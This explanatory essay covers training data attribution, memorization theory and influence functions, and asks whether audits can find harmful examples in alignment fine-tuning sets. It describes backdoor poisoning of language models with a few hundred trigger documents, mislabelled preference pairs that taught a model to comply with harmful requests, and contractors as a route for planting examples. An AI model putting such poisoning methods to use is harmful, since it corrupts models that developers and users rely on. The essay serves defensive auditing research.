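# Why rare training examples exert outsized influence, and whether data attribution can find them in alignment data

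## Fine-tuning data, influence and what an audit looks for

Training data attribution means trying to trace a model's behaviour back to its training examples. Some examples matter far more than others. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted 250 documents among as many as 260 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the language models trained on that text produced gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. By contrast, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, randomly discarded about 47,000 of the 62,562 examples they had for training a model to reason in Greek, and the average test score went from 69.5 to 69.0, a change far smaller than the measurement noise.

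The contrast matters for AI safety because developers use comparatively small sets of examples to shape how a model treats its users. A few bad examples could do real damage that thousands of good ones might not undo. An audit of such a set is meant to find the bad ones.

### How a model learns from a fine-tuning set

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The pretrained model can continue a document but makes a poor assistant, so they train it further on a much smaller fine-tuning set, which includes the examples meant to make it helpful and safe.

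In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each example is a conversation with a good answer written by a person or another model. Training makes that answer more probable by reducing the loss, which for each token of the answer is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The loss is 0.69 for a token given a 50% probability, 4.6 for one given 1%, and zero for one given 100%. The user's side of the conversation often doesn't count towards the loss. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues left it out, for instance, when they trained models on thousands of pieces of bad advice in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026).

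A model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Each training step averages the gradients of a small batch of examples and adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the loss. An example therefore affects the model only through its gradient, which is why so many attribution methods start with gradients.

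The gradient gives the slope of the loss at one point. Curvature is how that slope changes as the parameters move, and the Hessian is the table of numbers that records it. The same push moves the parameters much further in directions where the loss is almost flat than in directions where it curves steeply, because a small step in a steeply curved direction already reaches the bottom. The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so nobody computes it in full for a model with 7 billion parameters, where it would have about 49 billion billion entries.

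Much of the later training uses preference pairs instead of single answers. A pair consists of a prompt, an accepted answer and a rejected one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on such pairs directly, without first building a separate model to score answers. For a prompt $x$ with accepted answer $y_a$ and rejected answer $y_r$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_a\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_a\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

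Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before DPO began, $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the model is kept close to the frozen copy. The loss falls when the accepted answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Because only this difference affects the loss, *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a family of open Swiss models, notes that DPO can therefore lower the probability of both answers and shift the model towards text that resembles neither.

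A model learns from the difference between the two answers in a preference pair, so an auditor needs to compare them. Even when both answers look fine, the model can learn something from the pair, such as that longer answers are better. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), describes this length bias in unfiltered preference data. It also finds that DPO needs a strong contrast between the two answers to improve a model at all. If the labels are swapped, the model learns the opposite of what the pair's makers intended.

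Changing every parameter takes a lot of computing resources, so researchers often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). They freeze the model's large weight matrices and add to each a small trainable correction, called an adapter, which is the product of two thin matrices. The rank is the width of those matrices. For a square weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 16.8 million entries, a rank-32 adapter has about 262,000 parameters, or 1.6% as many. Paulo and colleagues used rank 32 throughout. LoRA also reduces the work of attribution, because an example's gradient covers only the adapter. However, much of the evidence on attribution therefore comes from adapters, and it may not fully apply to models that developers fine-tune in full.

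### How large the sets are

Most public fine-tuning sets come from open projects. The Apertus report puts its supervised set at about 3.8 million examples, although its table adds up to 4,184,087. The successor set, described in *Apertus 1.5* (2026), has 3,707,851 text examples. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) gives exact counts for the supervised and preference parts of Dolci, Ai2's recent fine-tuning data, and for UltraFeedback, an older, widely used set of preference pairs. The count for the preference set behind the earlier OLMo 2 models comes from *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, by researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. The last column below shows what share of each set 250 examples would make up.

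| Fine-tuning set | Kind | Examples | 250 examples as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | preference pairs | 61,135 | 0.41% |
| Dolci-Instruct-DPO | preference pairs | 259,922 | 0.10% |
| OLMo 2 DPO set | preference pairs | about 378,000 | 0.07% |
| Dolci-Instruct-SFT | supervised | 2,152,112 | 0.012% |
| Apertus 1.5, text part | supervised | 3,707,851 | 0.007% |
| Apertus | supervised | about 3.8 million | 0.007% |

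These datasets are small compared with pretraining data, but at a minute per example, one person working full time would need more than two years to read the Dolci pairs and more than thirty to read the Apertus set. Even crude checks find many faulty examples. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* filtered out missing or malformed messages before training, which cut the Dolci supervised set from 2,152,112 examples to 1,944,341.

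### Influence as a counterfactual

The influence of an example is the answer to a hypothetical question: how would the model behave if that example had not been there? In principle the experiment is simple. Train a model on the whole set $D$, train another on $D$ without the example $z$, and compare the two on some behaviour $\phi$, which could be the loss on a test question or the share of harmful requests that the model refuses:

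$$\text{influence}(z)=\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(\text{trained on } D)\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(\text{trained on } D \text{ without } z)\right]$$

The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over many training runs, which matters because training involves chance, both in the order of the examples and in the starting values of an adapter. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. They estimate that detecting a true difference of 3.2 points against that noise would take about 40 runs per condition. Their deletion of 47,000 examples therefore shows only that any effect was too small to detect, not that there was none. Paulo and colleagues were more careful, with twelve runs per condition. Their models gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time after training on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and about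 as often when a random fifth of the examples was left out.

Random deletion only measures the influence of the average example, though. In *Bergson*, a paper on a software library for data attribution, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens and looked for the tokens that supported its knowledge of biosecurity. Retraining without a random 10% of the tokens raised the loss on a biosecurity test by 0.003, while retraining without the 10% with the highest estimated influence raised it by 0.062, about twenty times as much.

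Researchers had to estimate each example's influence because measuring it directly is infeasible. It would take one retraining per example, or about 260,000 for the Dolci pairs, and repeated runs to average out the noise would add more. Data attribution methods instead give each example a score that estimates the result of that retraining. One family of methods, influence functions, computes the score from gradients and an approximate Hessian.

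Most of these methods score examples one at a time and assume that the effect of removing a group is roughly the sum of the single effects. That assumption can fail, so a group's influence needs to be measured separately. Suppose a set contains the same harmful example twice, and one copy is enough to teach the behaviour. Removing either copy alone changes nothing, so each has an influence of zero, but removing both makes the behaviour disappear.

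### Three meanings of "rare"

People who worry about rare examples can mean quite different things by the word.

An example may be rare because its content is unlike anything else in the dataset. Dolci contains a small cluster of requests for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas, and kill the nearby fish with the smell. The accepted answers contain the scene, and the rejected ones are refusals. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that a model trained on these pairs complies enthusiastically with such requests. Explanations of how this kind of rare example affects a model rely on memorization, since few or no other examples teach the same thing. An auditor can look for outliers, but most of them are harmless.

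A group of examples may also be small without being atypical. A planted example can be an ordinary request with a trigger phrase attached. Whether a model learns the pattern then depends on how many times it is repeated. The auditor has to find nearly all of these examples, because those that remain may be enough to sustain the behaviour.

Some groups of examples are numerous but make up a small share of the data. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) reports that Apertus 1.5 trained on approximately 16,000 refusal-style safety examples, which were much alike in form and made up 0.4% of the text set. Whether such a group has its intended effect depends on what the rest of the data teaches and how often each part repeats. During an earlier stage of training, the Apertus 1.5 team tried repeating a small portion of instruction data five times. Benchmark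 scores improved but safety got worse, which the team attributed to overfitting on the small refusal subsets.

Apertus 1.5 also includes 88 questions and answers about the Swiss AI Charter, the project's statement of principles for its models (the first Apertus had 226). An auditor who read a random thousand examples would find about four refusals, but would have roughly a 2% chance of finding any of the 88 charter examples.

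The number of examples and their share of the data can also have different effects. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only with a trigger, in a fine-tuning set. They needed roughly the same number of planted examples whether the set had 1,000 clean examples or 100,000. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found a case where share decides whether a model learns. They mixed biographies of 320,000 invented people into web text and trained a small 70-million-parameter model on the mixture. With biographies at 20% of the data, the model could recall almost none of the facts, even after training on each biography about 3,000 times. Accuracy began to rise only once the share passed 30%. Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity, which the model uses better on web text until the biographies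 are common enough to be worth storing. The model learned more biographies when the data included only a random subset of them, so that each one appeared more often.

I don't think these findings contradict each other. The likeliest explanation is that a backdoor is a single rule that takes up little of a model's capacity, whereas 320,000 biographies are 320,000 separate sets of facts. Harmful lessons in alignment data are probably closer to the backdoor, but each case has to be judged separately.

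### What an audit is for

An auditor may be looking for wrong labels, examples an attacker planted, or examples someone included in good faith that teach something unwanted. The search can start from a bad behaviour the model already shows, or it can happen before training.

Goodfire's work on OLMo 2 began with a query, the term attribution researchers use for a specific output or behaviour that they want to trace to training examples. Before DPO, the 7-billion-parameter model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After DPO, it still refused the bare request but complied in 95% of attempts when the request ended with a 50-word limit. Goodfire searched the 378,000 DPO pairs and found many in which the accepted answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. Ai2 had labelled the pairs automatically. Several language models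 answered each prompt, GPT-4o graded the answers, and the best became the accepted answer while a random other became the rejected one. Goodfire describes the pairs it found as apparently mislabelled, which seems right for some but is less clear for others. One rewards a poem that mocks a public figure's appearance, and whether that is an error depends on what the developer wants the model to do.

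Auditing data before training, if it works, avoids having to train a bad model first. The Apertus 1.5 team used a fairly ordinary method. They looked through a safety set they planned to use, found refusals of harmless prompts and occasionally harmful answers to dangerous ones, then had one model rewrite the responses and another check the results. It helped that they knew where to look and that the set was small, with 13,765 examples in the final mixture. Goodfire more ambitiously tried to predict what DPO on Dolci would teach a model, using only the preference pairs. Besides the fish stories, it found pairs that reward compliance when a harmful request is framed as fiction, and others that led the model to offer links on sensitive topics, almost all of them invented. Goodfire sells a product built on this method, so its findings call for some caution, but Ai2, which made the data, gives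 a matching account of the weakened refusals and the fish stories.

Planted examples are harder to find in one respect, because a backdoor stays inactive without its trigger and the auditor has no behaviour to trace from ordinary testing. Souly and colleagues point out that fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate to plant such examples.

All of this assumes that there are particular examples to find, which Rosser and Lee give reason to doubt for many behaviours in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They fine-tuned an Olmo 3 model on 25,000 examples and tried to stop it from telling users that their feelings are valid. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained such wording, yet deleting the 10% of examples that their attribution methods ranked as most responsible did not make the model say it any less. Their best guess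 is that the model had already learned an assistant's manner before fine-tuning, and that almost any conversational data would bring it out. Of the behaviours they tested, deletion clearly weakened only the refusal of harmful requests.

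## Why accurate learning requires memorizing rare examples

Neural networks tend to fit their training data almost perfectly, including examples that look useless. An image classifier often gets 95 to 100% of its training images right but only 50 to 80% of new ones. To reach that training accuracy, it has to fit blurred, odd and wrongly labelled images, whose labels it could not have worked out from the rest of the data. According to standard learning theory, fitting an outlier makes a model more complex and should not help it on new examples, so a well-tuned training method should avoid doing so.

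Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that memorizing rare examples can make a model more accurate. Much real data has a long tail, meaning many kinds of example that each appear rarely but together make up a sizeable part of the whole. On such data, a training algorithm that does not memorize rare examples makes more mistakes on new data than it needs to. However, an algorithm cannot memorize the useful rare examples without also memorizing useless ones.

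### Data as a mixture of small groups

Feldman models data as a mixture of subpopulations, groups of similar examples in which learning one example helps with the others. For example, photographs labelled "bird" divide into species, and each species divides into close-ups, birds in foliage and birds in the sky. The groups don't have to match any category a person would name, because they depend on how the algorithm represents its inputs.

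In the simplest version there are $N$ subpopulations, each a single point with one correct label. The algorithm receives $n$ labelled examples drawn at random and then has to label new ones from the same source. It has the overall distribution of subpopulation frequencies, but not the frequency of any particular subpopulation. It often can't predict a subpopulation's label without an example from it, because the labelling rule is too complicated to infer from the other subpopulations.

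Some subpopulations will appear in the training set exactly once. To label such a singleton correctly, the algorithm usually has to memorize it. For a training algorithm $A$, a training set $S$ and an example $i$ with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$, Feldman defines memorization as

$$\text{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

Here $h$ is the trained model and $S^{\setminus i}$ is the training set without example $i$. If models label a blurry photograph correctly 95% of the time when it was in their training set and 10% of the time when it wasn't, its memorization is 0.85. For a typical photograph, the rates might be 99% and 98%, which gives 0.01. Memorization is an example's influence on the model's result on that same example, or self-influence.

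Average memorization over a training set equals the gap between accuracy on the training data and accuracy on new data. A classifier that scores 100% on its training images and 76% on new ones has an average memorization of about 0.24. Researchers have often called this gap overfitting and treated memorization as the same thing. The survey *SoK* (Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis, 2023) rejects equating the two, partly because the gap is an average and cannot show which examples a model memorized.

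### What an unfitted singleton costs

Feldman's main theorem puts a price on each singleton that the algorithm gets wrong:

$$\text{err}(A)\;\ge\;\text{opt}+\tau_1\cdot\mathbb{E}\left[\text{number of singletons that } A \text{ gets wrong}\right]$$

The left side is the expected error on new data. The term $\text{opt}$ is the lowest expected error that any algorithm could reach with the same amount of data, and it is above zero because some subpopulations never appear in training at all. The price per singleton is

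$$\tau_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}$$

where $\alpha$ is the frequency of a subpopulation and the averages run over the frequencies it might have. The probability that one given draw comes from the subpopulation and the other $n-1$ do not is $\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$. The denominator is the average of this probability, and the numerator weights it by $\alpha$ once more. The ratio is therefore the expected frequency of a subpopulation, given that exactly one example of it has turned up.

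The proof starts from an algorithm's total error, which is the sum, over subpopulations, of each one's frequency times the chance that the algorithm mislabels it. A subpopulation seen once has expected frequency $\tau_1$ regardless of its label, because the model draws labels and frequencies independently. The best algorithm correctly labels every subpopulation it has seen, so each singleton that another algorithm mislabels adds $\tau_1$ to that algorithm's error. The full theorem includes similar terms for subpopulations seen twice, three times and so on.

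Feldman works through an example with 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow a Zipf distribution, so the $i$-th most common has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. The most common subpopulation makes up almost 9% of the data, and the rarest fewer than two examples in a million. About 17% of the training examples, or 8,500, are singletons, and $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$. Getting one singleton wrong adds roughly one error per 100,000 new examples. Getting all of them wrong would add 0.17 × 0.47, or 8 percentage points, to the error rate. With ten equally common classes, guessing is right a tenth of the time, so the increase is about 7 points, on top of an unavoidable error of about 15%. With two classes, guessing is right half the time, and the increase is 4 points.

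How much accuracy an algorithm loses by ignoring singletons depends on how much of the data lies in subpopulations with a frequency near $1/n$, which are rare enough to appear once in training and common enough to appear again later. If every subpopulation is either common enough to appear many times or rarer than about $1/(2n^2)$, an algorithm can ignore all the singletons and lose at most $1/n$ in accuracy, even if the data has a long tail and the training set is full of singletons.

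Limiting memorization across a whole dataset also lowers accuracy more for a smaller group than for a larger one that is equally varied. Feldman considers a training method that caps every example's memorization at 0.5, as strong regularization (a penalty that keeps a model simple) or some privacy protections might. For a group with 5,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, the cap lowers accuracy by about 1.5 points. For a group with the same variety but only 10,000 examples, it lowers accuracy by about 3.5 points.

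### Why useless examples come along with useful ones

An algorithm would do best to memorize only the singletons whose subpopulations will come up again, but one example isn't enough to identify which subpopulations those are.

Feldman illustrates this with data that has two levels of rarity. Half of the data comes from 500 subpopulations that each have a frequency of one in a thousand, and the other half comes from 500,000 that each have a frequency of one in a million. A typical training set of 1,000 examples contains about 184 singletons (examples that are the only one from their subpopulation) from the first half and about 500 from the second. The 184 are well worth memorizing because their subpopulations make up 18.4% of all future data, while the 500 are nearly worthless because theirs make up only 0.05%. But the algorithm can't use counts to separate the two groups, since all 684 examples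 are singletons, so it must either memorize all of them or give up the 18.4%.

The same reasoning applies when some labels are wrong. The best strategy is still to fit the label on a singleton if it is more likely to be right than any other label. Not fitting it raises the expected error by $\tau_1$ times the margin between the probability of the given label and that of the next most likely one. If a fifth of all labels are replaced at random, this margin is still at least 0.8. In a well-represented subpopulation, however, memorizing a wrong label would only do harm, because the correct labels around it show what the answer should be.

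If this carries over to preference data, a mislabelled pair should have the most effect when the dataset has no similar pairs. The correct labels on thousands of ordinary refusals would mostly outweigh one wrong label among them, but there would be no similar pairs to offset a wrong label on a strange request, such as the fish stories that Goodfire found in Dolci.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the theory for failing to separate valid but atypical examples from noise. It argues that the two have very different effects on fairness, robustness and privacy, and that methods which suppress memorization to protect privacy discard atypical examples along with the noise. The problem is real, but it isn't a flaw in the proof, which shows that frequencies alone cannot separate the two, though other information might.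 The paper points to an earlier proposal to compare separately trained models on how they judge an example and how easily small changes to the input mislead them. An auditor also has an advantage over the training algorithm, because a person or another model can read an unusual example and judge whether it teaches something good.

### Testing the theory on images

Feldman's theorem assumes a particular way of generating data, so nobody can check it directly on a real dataset. But it predicts that real models memorize many examples, that these examples improve accuracy, and that many of them help with only a few similar test cases. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) tests these predictions on three labelled image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes) and ImageNet (about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes).

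The obstacle was again the number of training runs. Estimating a probability with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ takes on the order of $1/\sigma^2$ trials, so leaving out each of $n$ examples in turn would take about $n/\sigma^2$ training runs, or 5 million for 50,000 examples and a $\sigma$ of 0.1.

Feldman and Zhang instead trained each model on a random 70% of the data. For any one image, about 70% of the models had seen it and 30% had not, so they could compare the two groups:

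$$\widehat{\text{mem}}(i)=\Pr[\text{correct on } i\mid i \text{ in the subset}]-\Pr[\text{correct on } i\mid i \text{ not in the subset}]$$

Every model counts towards the estimate for every image, so the number of runs no longer grows with the dataset, and about $1/\sigma^2$ runs are enough for a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Checking the same models' answers on a test image instead gives the influence of each training image on that test image. They trained 2,000 models for ImageNet and 4,000 for each of the other two datasets. By their error bound, this keeps the standard deviation of each estimate below about 0.05 for ImageNet and 0.035 for the others.

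The estimates differ slightly from true leave-one-out values because each model trains on only part of the data. On CIFAR-100, models trained on 70% of the data reached 72.3% accuracy, compared with about 76% for the full set. The method needs far fewer runs but still takes a lot of computation. Training one ImageNet model took about 50 hours on eight GPUs, so all 2,000 models took about 800,000 GPU-hours.

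About 32% of ImageNet's training images had an estimated memorization of at least 0.3. Some of the highest-scoring images were atypical but correctly labelled, and others were ambiguous or mislabelled, as the theory predicts. When Feldman and Zhang removed that 32% and retrained, test accuracy fell by about 3.4 points, compared with about 2.6 points when they removed the same number of images at random. The difference is modest, but the memorized images include the mislabelled ones, and removing those should improve accuracy. Most of the randomly chosen images were easy ones that the model could do without.

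In the more specific test, Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs in which one training image strongly affects one test image. They counted a pair if both images had the same label, the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25, and including it in training raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points.

| Dataset | Pairs found | Test images affected | Share of the test set | Affected by only one training image |
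|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

On ImageNet, 1,298 of the 1,462 affected test images each depended strongly on just one training image out of more than a million. The low count for MNIST also fits the theory, because handwritten digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples.

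Some of the effect comes from how people collected the images. Nearly all the pairs with an influence above 0.4 were near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, and CIFAR-100 is known for having many such images. A model that has memorized one of them needs to learn almost nothing more to get the other right, so these pairs are weak evidence about rare subpopulations in the world. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs were similar pictures from different sources.

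An approximation that saves computing time can miss almost all of the memorization in a network. Feldman and Zhang also trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, kept its internal representation of each image, and retrained only the last layer on each random subset, which took 720 times less computing time. This method found 38 images with a memorization score above 0.25, while retraining the whole network found 18,099. The earlier layers had already moved the unusual images close to others of their class, so the last layer had little left to memorize.

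### Suppressing memorization

In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) tested the theory by limiting how freely networks could memorize. They gave each training image an extra, random label and attached a small classifier trained to predict that label from the network's internal representation. Random labels follow no pattern, so the classifier can succeed only if the representation still identifies individual images. On ImageNet, the classifier got about 70% of the random labels right, even though the network itself had trained only on the real ones. They then penalized the network whenever the classifier succeeded.

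On CIFAR-100 the penalty lowered test accuracy, as the long-tail theory predicts. On a version of ImageNet with very unequal class sizes, the network could no longer recognize the classes with few training images. But on the full ImageNet, suppressing memorization raised test accuracy by 1.5 points, to 68.5%.

There are two good reasons to doubt that the last result is a counterexample to the theorem. First, the theorem compares an algorithm with the best possible one, and a network that misclassifies almost a third of its test images is far from that. A penalty could make it less accurate on rare cases and still fix more errors elsewhere. Second, the penalty acted only on the last layer, and Becker and colleagues found that memorization moved to earlier layers instead of disappearing. When they suppressed memorization in all twelve layers, the gain vanished.

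Becker and colleagues' explanation is close to Feldman's. If a class has many images, the features they share are real features of the class, and pushing the network towards them helps. If it has few, the shared features may be accidents of the sample, so memorizing the individual images is safer. In line with this, the penalty stopped helping when the team trained on smaller fractions of ImageNet, and it helped a great deal when they added wrong labels.

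### How far the influence reaches

In this theory, a rare training example strongly affects predictions on a few test examples and has little effect on the rest. Feldman and Zhang removed from CIFAR-100 every training image that appeared in their high-influence pairs (at most 1,015 of 50,000). Test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test images in the pairs, it fell from 72% to 45%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost. On the other 9,112 test images, accuracy barely changed.

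Feldman's mathematical argument also gives a training example no effect outside its own subpopulation. Real images never repeat exactly, so Feldman extends the model to subpopulations with many different members. The extension assumes coupling, meaning that a model's prediction on a training example tends to match its predictions on the rest of that example's subpopulation. Failing to fit a singleton then adds $\tau_1$ times the strength of the coupling to the expected error. Feldman proves that coupling holds for some linear classifiers, and it clearly holds for methods that copy the label of the nearest training example if the subpopulations are far enough apart. It is a plausible guess for neural networks, because they resemble both.

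The theory therefore explains only part of what worries an auditor of alignment data. It gives a reason to expect that a model trained on the fish stories will keep complying with requests for fish stories, but no reason to expect the model to become more compliant in general. The theory also concerns classification, where an answer is right or wrong, whereas fine-tuning changes the probabilities a model assigns to many different answers.

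Memorized examples can help with a somewhat wider range of inputs if the model can combine them. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, study a linear model whose inputs contain a few features each, some common and some very rare. They prove that a model which fits all its training data recovers most of the rare features, including many it saw only once. It can then handle an input that contains several of these features, even if they never appeared together in training. When the labels are noisy, the error is roughly proportional to the noise and to the number of rare features in the input.

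They also tried this with small neural networks that had to add up three numbers shown as images. Most of the images were handwritten digits, but ten were characters from other alphabets, each with an assigned value and each shown exactly once in training. The test used sums containing two of these characters, a combination the networks had never seen. A network that processed each image separately and added the results had a test loss of 0.18. Strong weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that prevents memorization, raised its test loss to 2.87, though its training loss was still only 0.02. A network that mixed the three images together from its first layer failed both with and without strong weight decay, with a loss of about 23.

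The experiment suggests that one example can affect inputs that don't look much like it, provided the network's design lets it reuse the example's parts. But the networks were small and the task was artificial. Zhou and colleagues also note that memorization can hurt composition when a rare feature is mislabelled. The error would presumably spread to every combination that includes that feature.

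### Memorization in language models

*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) adapted Feldman's definition to text. A language model has no single label to predict, so they measured the share of a document's tokens that the model predicts correctly from the preceding tokens. A document's counterfactual memorization is the difference in that share between models trained on it and models that weren't. For each of three text datasets, they took about 2.1 million documents and trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of those documents.

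The highest-scoring documents were mostly odd in form: text in capital letters, tables and lists, or pages in several languages. An article entirely in capitals, for example, scored 0.65. Ordinary news reports about specific events scored lower. Pages produced from a template scored lowest, with near-identical notices about stock options at about 0.04. The hardest documents also scored low, because the models couldn't predict them even after training on them.

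The more familiar kind of memorization, in which a model reproduces a training text word for word, becomes more likely the more often the text appears in the training data. Repetition instead lowers counterfactual memorization scores, because removing one copy leaves the others in place. Among roughly 38,000 news articles with near-duplicates, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between an article's score and its number of near-duplicates.

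An auditor who searches by memorization will therefore find examples with unusual content but tend to miss small groups of similar ones. Each of Souly and colleagues' 250 planted documents would probably have a memorization score close to zero on the trigger, because the model would still learn it from the other 249.

For most news articles held out from training, again no single training article made any real difference to the model's accuracy. The largest effects came from near copies. One held-out article differed from a training article only in the start of its web address, and training on that copy raised the model's accuracy on the held-out article by 38 points. For two differently worded reports of the same ice hockey game, the effect was about 7 points. Articles with a memorization above 0.4 tended to influence others less than those just below 0.4, probably because many were low-quality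 text with no information that would help the model with other articles.

Zhang and colleagues trained models with only about 112 million parameters for 60 passes over the data, although the models began to overfit after about five. More passes meant more memorization, so one shouldn't apply the scores directly to a large model that sees its fine-tuning data two or three times. Zhang and colleagues suspect that larger models would show strong influence between documents that share meaning but no wording. Training hundreds of large models to find out would be prohibitively expensive. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) uses the same definition as a reference in its search for a measure that needs less compute.

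Pretraining also complicates the theory, because a language model begins fine-tuning with a great deal of knowledge, whereas Feldman's algorithm can't label a subpopulation until it has seen an example from it. An example that is the only one of its kind in the fine-tuning set may resemble thousands in the pretraining data, so the model has little need to memorize it. This fits Rosser and Lee's guess about why deleting fine-tuning examples did not stop their model from validating users' feelings. The theory should apply best when the pretrained model would not have given the fine-tuning answer, which is probably true of many harmful examples.

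Feldman's theorem concerns only labels, but there are also theoretical results on how much of a training example a model has to retain. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) describes tasks in which every sufficiently accurate model must encode nearly all the information in a large part of its training examples, even though most of that information is irrelevant to the task. One of these tasks is a variant of predicting the next symbol in a sequence, which is what language models do. The result holds for any training algorithm and any type of model. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a class of problems in which only one training example is relevant. Both results depend on specially constructed problems, and neither establishes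 how much of a fine-tuning example a real language model has to retain.

### What happens after the memorized examples are gone

If memorized examples are the ones that put privacy at risk, deleting them and retraining might reduce that risk. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) tried this in *The Privacy Onion Effect*. They used a membership inference attack, which guesses from a model's output whether an example was in its training set. These attacks work best on outliers, which are also the examples that models memorize most.

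Carlini and colleagues ran the attack on 200,000 models to rank the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, by how exposed they were. When tuned to raise a false alarm only once in 10,000 times, the attack correctly identified 1.5% of training images. Leaving the 5,000 most exposed images out of the count lowered this to 0.1%, so deleting them should have made the attack 15 times less successful. After the researchers deleted them and retrained, however, the attack still identified 0.6% of the remaining images, because some that had been safe were now exposed.

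The researchers ruled out several simple explanations. Noise was not the cause, because the ranking was almost identical when they repeated it with a separate set of models. The smaller dataset was not the cause either, because deleting 5,000 random images had no such effect. They also tested whether the deletion had freed capacity that the network then used to memorize other images. They replaced the deleted images with 5,000 unrelated pictures with random labels, which the network would have to memorize, and the newly exposed images were still exposed.

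The effect depended on which images lay nearby. Carlini and colleagues took ten images that had become much easier to identify after the deletion, and for each one removed only the 25 training images that had made it hardest to identify. Removing those 25 produced more than half the effect of deleting all 5,000. In Feldman's terms, removing an image's few close relatives from the training set makes it a singleton.

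An example's memorization score therefore depends on the rest of the dataset. Deleting the highest-scoring examples from a fine-tuning set changes the scores of those that remain, so anyone relying on those scores would have to recompute them first. Deleting in small steps does not avoid this problem. When Carlini and colleagues removed 100 images at a time and re-ranked the rest after each step, they deleted mostly the same images, and the remaining ones were just as exposed.

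## Why a few examples can outweigh thousands of others

Feldman's theory explains why an accurate model has to memorize rare examples, but not how one example, or a few hundred, can move the model's parameters when hundreds of thousands of others train the same parameters. This can happen because a parameter change that greatly lowers the loss on the rare examples may not affect the loss on the rest, in which case training on the rest doesn't counteract it.

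### The influence function

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted a technique from 1970s statistics to machine learning. The technique calculates how the trained parameters would change if an example's weight were changed slightly, rather than if the example were deleted.

Let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that minimize the average training loss $R(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_i L(z_i,\theta)$. Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$, so that the new parameters $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ minimize $R(\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)$. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

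$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon)=0$$

If $\epsilon$ is small, the parameters move by a small amount $\Delta$. The gradient of $R$ was zero before the move, so afterwards it is about $H\Delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian of $R$. The example's own gradient barely changes. The condition becomes $H\Delta+\epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)\approx0$, and therefore

$$\Delta\approx-\epsilon\,H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

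Each example has a weight of $1/n$ in the average, so removing $z$ means setting $\epsilon=-1/n$. Multiplying the parameter change by the gradient of a behaviour $\phi$ gives the change in that behaviour. Influence is the negative of that change, so

$$\text{influence}(z)\approx-\frac1n\,\nabla\phi(\hat\theta)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The query gradient $\nabla\phi$ shows which parameter changes would alter the behaviour, and the example gradient $\nabla L$ shows which way the example pulls the parameters. The inverse Hessian converts that pull into a change in the parameters.

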